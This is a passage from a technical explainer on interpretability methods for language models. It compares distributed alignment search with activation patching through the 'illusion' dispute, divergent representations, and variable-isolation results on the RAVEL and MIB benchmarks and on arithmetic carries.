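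They demonstrate this on the toy network's third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the neuron's direction splits as follows:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

The output depends on the first part but not the second. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying along the first part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

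The calculation is correct but doesn't reproduce the test. Makelov and colleagues rescale the first part to length 1 before they copy along it. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but it removes the loss and gives an output of 5. However, the halfway direction also passes the test, because a network with a single output reads only one direction, and rescaling turns both candidates into that direction. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron. So neither version of the test can show that the halfway direction is the wrong one in the toy network. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix reads 768 dimensions, so a direction can fail the test even after rescaling, as the one in the MLP did.

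Wu and colleagues' next argument doesn't depend on this calculation. A program that computes x − x + x returns its input, and it can be described as copying the input through either the first term or the last. They see the toy network the same way, because more than one high-level model can pass the test that DAS applies. Testing more variables at once can narrow the choice, but they still expect complex networks to have several correct descriptions.

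They also think the evidence from real models is weak, partly because of the choice of metric. The direction in the MLP flips only 4.2% of answers, which they would read as a failure to find anything. Their own work on Alpaca reached about 85%, even on inputs unlike the training data. A large percentage change in the logit difference can also be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model behaves the same.

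That example is valid but very different from the case in the table. GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also argue that several heads jointly send the signal, so we should not expect any single component to flip the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so it only had to produce one answer. Wu and colleagues compare this to a high-level model that always returns the source answer, which would fit almost any network. They would instead train on many examples and test on different ones. Their objection weakens the experiment as evidence about DAS in normal use, but it matters less for the link to ROME, which also changes one fact at a time.

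Wu and colleagues then used DAS to search for the position signal themselves. In layer 8, accuracy was 48% for the attention output and about 70% for the residual stream after the layer, but only 4% for the MLP's hidden neurons. When they left out one head at a time, accuracy fell most for heads 6 and 10, which earlier research had identified. Someone who relied on accuracy would therefore have found the right part of the model and ignored the MLP. Accuracy for the residual stream fell to 45% after layer 9 and 2% after layer 10, so DAS didn't make the last layers look important for this variable.

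### Departures from natural activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which Satchel Grant and colleagues first posted in November 2025, treats the dispute as part of a wider problem. An intervention can create what they call a divergent representation, an activation that no ordinary input would produce. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid producing such outside points. They also measured divergence in language models with three methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task.

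Activation patching avoids the problem at the patched site, though not in the patched run as a whole.

A departure from natural activations can be harmless if the next matrix maps it to zero, because the output doesn't change. Whether that is enough depends on what the researcher claims. In the toy network, copying the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and copying the halfway direction gives (3, 2, 1). Neither activation occurs naturally, but both produce the same output as the natural (5, 0, 5). Both departures are harmless if the claim is only that the patched network returns 5, but the second is harmful if the claim is that the network normally sends the number through the neurons that the patch changed.

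Grant and colleagues also give an example in which two real signals cancel. The output is

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, exactly the source answer, although the output normally depends only on h₃ and h₄. Copying h₁ and h₂ together changes nothing. They think such exact balance is unlikely in practice.

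The problem doesn't require training either. In another example, adding the average difference between two classes changes the network's decision, but for one of the inputs it works by activating a neuron that is off in every natural run. Such a change can look harmless in one context and produce a wrong answer in another, and no experiment can test every context.

Their proposed remedy is an extra term in the DAS loss. For each pair, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patched activation is supposed to have. This average is the counterfactual latent vector **c**. If **h** is the patched activation, the training minimises

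DAS loss + ε × (½|**h** − **c**|² − ½ cos(**h**, **c**))

where ε sets the weight of the new term. On the price task, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

They tested a second version on a small artificial task with ten classes, applying the term only to the subspaces that carry the variables and leaving out the usual DAS loss. The distance between patched and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also transferred better to classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, larger distances correlated with poorer transfer.

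Staying close to natural activations should help with some dormant routes. In the toy network, the new term would favour the direction (1, 0, 1), along which the inputs move the activation. Copying along it gives (5, 0, 5), the same as activation patching. But Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden route is active, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. They also didn't try the loss on the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, an obvious test.

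### What it means for a model to use a direction

The two sides agree on more of the data than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues obtained nearly the same accuracies as Makelov and colleagues for the MLP and the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. Experiments can test whether a direction works on new sentences, whether the whole activation has an effect, and whether a random MLP contains a similar direction.

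The remaining disagreement is largely about what it means for a model to use a direction. Makelov and colleagues require the direction to carry the information in ordinary runs and pass it on to the output. They look for an effect that remains when the ignored part of the direction is removed, known components that write along the direction, and agreement with the results of patching whole components. Wu and colleagues ask whether copying activations along the direction produces the results that a high-level model predicts. They would accept high accuracy on varied examples outside the training set as evidence, and aligning several variables at once would give them more confidence.

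The MLP direction fails both standards because it depends on its ignored part and flips very few answers. A harder case would be a direction with high accuracy on new inputs at a site where copying the whole activation does nothing. Wu and colleagues could accept it as one correct description of the network, while Makelov and colleagues would suspect a dormant route. Neither group found a clear example in a language model. The stricter standard is the right one for mapping the components that a model relies on in ordinary runs, because controlling the answer doesn't show how the model normally reaches it.

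Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking more than the result's effect on the output. If the residual stream is patched at the last token after layer 8, no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. But the residual stream at one token is a bottleneck only for that token. All of the off-route sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz found were in the residual stream, so using DAS there does not rule out a dormant pathway.

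## Separating variables that share one activation

Activation patching is the safer way to measure how much a model's answer depends on a site, but researchers often want to know which variable the site holds. One activation can hold several variables, and copying the whole activation changes them all. The strongest reason to use DAS is that it copies only a learned subspace, which may change one variable and leave the rest alone.

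### Changing a city's country but not its language

When a model reads "Paris", the vector at that token has to support several continuations, such as the country in "Paris is in the country of" and the language in "People in Paris speak". If a researcher replaces the vector with the one for Tokyo, the answers may become "Japan" and "Japanese". That would show that the vector carries both facts, but not whether the model stores them separately. If it does, copying some part of the Tokyo vector should change the country to "Japan" and leave the language as "French".

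In an invented example, the vector has two entries, and later layers read them as follows:

country score = h₁

language score = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

A negative score means France or French, and a positive score means Japan or Japanese. The vector is (−1, −0.5) for Paris and (1, 0.5) for Tokyo, so both scores are −1 for Paris and +1 for Tokyo.

| What is copied from Tokyo to Paris | Country score | Language score |
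|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| The whole vector | 1 | 1 |
| The part along (0.97, 0.23) | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| The part along (0.80, −0.60) | −0.20 | −1 |
| The part along (0.94, −0.34) | 0.45 | −0.55 |

A search that rewards only a change of country finds the direction (0.97, 0.23), which has the largest effect on the country score but also changes the language. The direction (0.80, −0.60) has no effect on the language, but the model still places Paris in France. Copying along (0.94, −0.34) gets both answers right. This direction separates the variables best, even though its effect on the country score is smaller than the largest possible, at 1.45 compared with 2 for the whole vector.

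### The RAVEL benchmark

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this requirement into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Each intervention gets two scores:

- Cause is how often the answer changes to the source's value when the prompt asks about the target attribute.
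- Isolation is how often the answer stays the same when the prompt asks about another attribute.

The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives results for Llama2-7B, where Huang and colleagues intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the name and kept the best layer. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, which it learns without attribute labels.

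| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would fail on the target attribute but preserve all the others. Copying the whole vector is worse than that, and ordinary DAS is only slightly better. Ordinary DAS trains only on prompts where the answer should change. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, also trains on prompts where it should not:

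loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes

Larger subspaces generally had higher cause scores but lower isolation scores, perhaps because the extra dimensions also transfer other facts about the source city.

Country and language were one of the hardest pairs to separate, along with latitude and longitude. Even multi-task DAS could not separate either pair, although it could separate language from continent. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from a particular training procedure. The model may work out a city's language partly from its country. If so, changing Paris's country to Japan would also change its language, even if the intervention copied only the country. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the test to sparse autoencoders, nevertheless illustrates success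 with an intervention that moves Paris to Japan but keeps its language French.

The results also show at which layers an attribute becomes separable. For a city's country, the isolation score of multi-task DAS rises from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaks. Copying the whole vector can show that a layer contains the country, but not how separate the country is from the other information in that layer.

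### Pairs with a third possible answer

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller and colleagues includes part of RAVEL in its causal-variable track. The other tasks are choosing the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, answering school science questions from the ARC dataset, and adding two-digit numbers. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model appears in every task. The benchmark fixes the pairs of inputs in advance and excludes those the model gets wrong without any intervention.

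In many of the pairs, neither run produces the expected answer by itself. The addition example in the table comes from the benchmark, and the other examples illustrate how its pairs work.

| Variable to copy | Base input and answer | Source input and answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 |
| Position of the correct option | Options A, B, C, D; answer D | Options W, X, Y, Z; answer X | B |
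| Letter of the correct option | Options A, B, C, D; answer D | Options W, X, Y, Z; answer X | X |
| Country | "People in Paris speak"; French | "Tokyo is in the country of"; Japan | French |

In the addition example, adding 17 and 25 produces a carry from the ones digits, but adding 30 and 47 does not. Copying only the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. Copying the entire last layer would change it to 77.

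Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with three methods that learn a mask to select from ready-made components of the activation. These components are neurons, sparse autoencoder features, or principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The table omits principal components because they generally did no better than neurons. It gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

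| Variable and model | DAS | Mask over neurons | Mask over autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Option position, ARC, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
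| Option letter, ARC, Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except the carry in Gemma-2, where Mueller and colleagues judge the results to be at chance. They don't find its lead surprising, since DAS is the only method that uses the hypothesis to construct its features rather than just to select them.

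For the city attributes, half of the prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so leaving the activation unchanged would again score about 50%. Patching the whole vector does no better on average. DAS is clearly better for the continent, but its scores for the country are modest, particularly in Llama-3.1.

The carry scores in Llama-3.1 overstate the evidence for a carry variable. They combine pairs chosen to change the carry with random pairs, and the apparent carry variable disappeared on the random pairs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may store it non-linearly.

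### When whole activations are enough

Activation patching can isolate a variable if the site contains only that variable, or if the other variables there don't affect the answer. In the colour questions, copying the whole vector at the best layer of Qwen-2.5 transfers the position of the correct option with 99% accuracy, compared with 100% for DAS. At that site, the model has apparently found the right option but not yet retrieved its letter. Accuracy averaged over layers is 49% for the whole vector and 78% for DAS, because most sites don't separate the two variables as well.

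Variables can also be in different components. When GPT-2 small has to choose the right name, four heads signal which name to avoid, using both the name itself and its position in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues tried every assignment of these heads to the two variables and settled on three for position (7.3, 7.9 and 8.6) and one for the name (8.10).

Each assignment's score is the mean squared error between the predicted and measured logit difference, so lower is better. Whole heads had an error of 2.45 for the position and 2.82 for the name. DAS subspaces within the heads reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. For the name, this is still a root-mean-square error of about 1.4 logits, nearly as large as the change of about 1.5 that swapping the name alone should cause. The evidence for the position is stronger, because swapping it should change the logit difference by about 4.

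*Bucketing the Good Apples* shows how much whole-vector patching can reveal with well-chosen pairs. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that it finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Copying the whole vector at layer 15 supports this for the first three statements and the last, but not for the six in between. The failure shows which inputs the hypothesis doesn't fit, although it doesn't reveal what the model does with them.

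### Newer results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition based on MIB. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the features through tanh, which limits their size, and the second also adds a small neural network. The table compares the first extension with DAS in Llama-3.1, again with the best layer in brackets.

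| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |

These are large improvements for the city attributes, so the weak country scores were at least partly due to the search. The neural network version performed about the same, and the team did not submit it for the carry.

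Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may construct a variable that the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues showed for unrestricted maps. The added network operates only during training, which should limit this risk. The unchanged carry score is also weak evidence that this didn't happen, because a method that could construct any variable should have improved that score too. But neither observation replaces a control, such as running the same method on an untrained model.

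A learned subspace can also leave the other attributes unchanged because it fails to transfer the target attribute. *Bucketing the Good Apples* trained multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy on held-out data was only 14.3%. Swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking cities worked about 98% of the time, but swaps between cities with different languages generally failed. The paper concludes that training isolated the language only by losing most of the information about it.

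The successful swaps are weak evidence even for English and Spanish. When both cities have the same language, the expected answer is the one the model already gives, so a subspace that did nothing would also pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that a subspace carries the language. Benchmark results for these swaps should be reported separately from those where the answer should stay the same, because a single average can hide the difference.

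### A region of half the activation

Addition allows a particularly strict test, because swapping the carry should change one known digit and nothing else. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looked for the carry in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and the final one after further training. For example, the base input could be 1232 + 1322 = 2554 and the source input 4117 + 2417 = 6534. Only the source has a carry into the tens column, so copying that carry into the base run should change the answer from 2554 to 2564.

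The study trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 such pairs. It screened layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 at two places in the text: after the model had worked out the preceding column and just before it worked out the affected one. The study selected layer 7 just before the affected column for both versions of the model. The table shows the results on 64 new pairs.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
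|---|---|---|
| Size of the learned region | 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions (52.2%) | 2,102 of 4,096 dimensions (51.3%) |
| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Affected digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

Neither region isolates the carry. After supervised fine-tuning, the swap changed other digits in more than a third of cases but almost never the one it should have changed. In the final version, it usually changed no digits.

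The size of these subspaces would be a problem even if they had worked better. A carry has only two values, so if the model stores it linearly, one direction should be enough to switch between them. A random subspace with half of the dimensions transfers, on average, half of the difference along any given direction, so identifying a subspace this large barely narrows down where in the activation the carry is. It still specifies a layer and a token, but the choice of layer 7 means little when the swap fails there.

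A large subspace is easier to justify for a variable with many values. RAVEL has 158 countries and 159 languages, and the best subspaces for most of its attributes had 512 or 2,048 of 4,096 dimensions. For a yes/no variable, the Alpaca experiments by Wu and colleagues are a better comparison. Their successful subspaces used only 5–10% of the dimensions for each variable and also worked on new inputs.

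Other methods did not find a usable carry either. Linear probes on the activation at the end of the prompt predicted whether there was a carry with average accuracies of 71% and 74% in the two versions, against 57% for always guessing the more common label. But moving the activation along the probe's direction had no measurable effect on the model's answer.

The study also used activation patching at layer 27 on the eight tokens before the affected column. This never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs, possibly because the carry is spread over more tokens or layers.

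### Which question each method can answer

Activation patching measures how much the answer depends on all the differences between the two runs at a site. With suitable input pairs, DAS tests whether changing part of that site can change one variable and leave the others the same. The difficulty of separating country and language suggests that a site can strongly affect the answer even when its variables can't be separated. Intervening on a subspace that passes the DAS test can also affect the answer more than the model's own use of the site does.

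The whole-vector score is a sound reference for effect size only when the expected answer is the same as the source input's answer. The teacher sentence pair meets this condition because the expected answer is the full stop, which the model also gives for the source sentence. If a learned direction then has a larger effect than patching the whole vector at the same site, it does something that the model's own activation there does not.

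This reasoning fails for the carry. Copying a complete layer from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives 77, and its effect on the log odds of 32 against 42 could be positive, negative or zero, since neither is the answer to 30 + 47. Copying only a subspace that isolates the carry perfectly should make 32 much more likely, so its effect could easily exceed that of the whole vector without being an overestimate. The same is true when the answer should remain "French" and copying the whole vector changes it to "Japanese".

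Sometimes a researcher can avoid the conflict by choosing a source that shares the other variable. Berlin and Vienna are in different countries, but people in both mainly speak German. If the base prompt is "Berlin is in the country of" and the source prompt is "Vienna is in the country of", the expected answer after patching is "Austria", which is also the source's own answer. Activation patching then gives a baseline for how strongly the answer depends on the site, and swapping only a learned country subspace should not have a much larger effect. Swapping the same subspace between Paris and Tokyo can then test whether it leaves the language unchanged.
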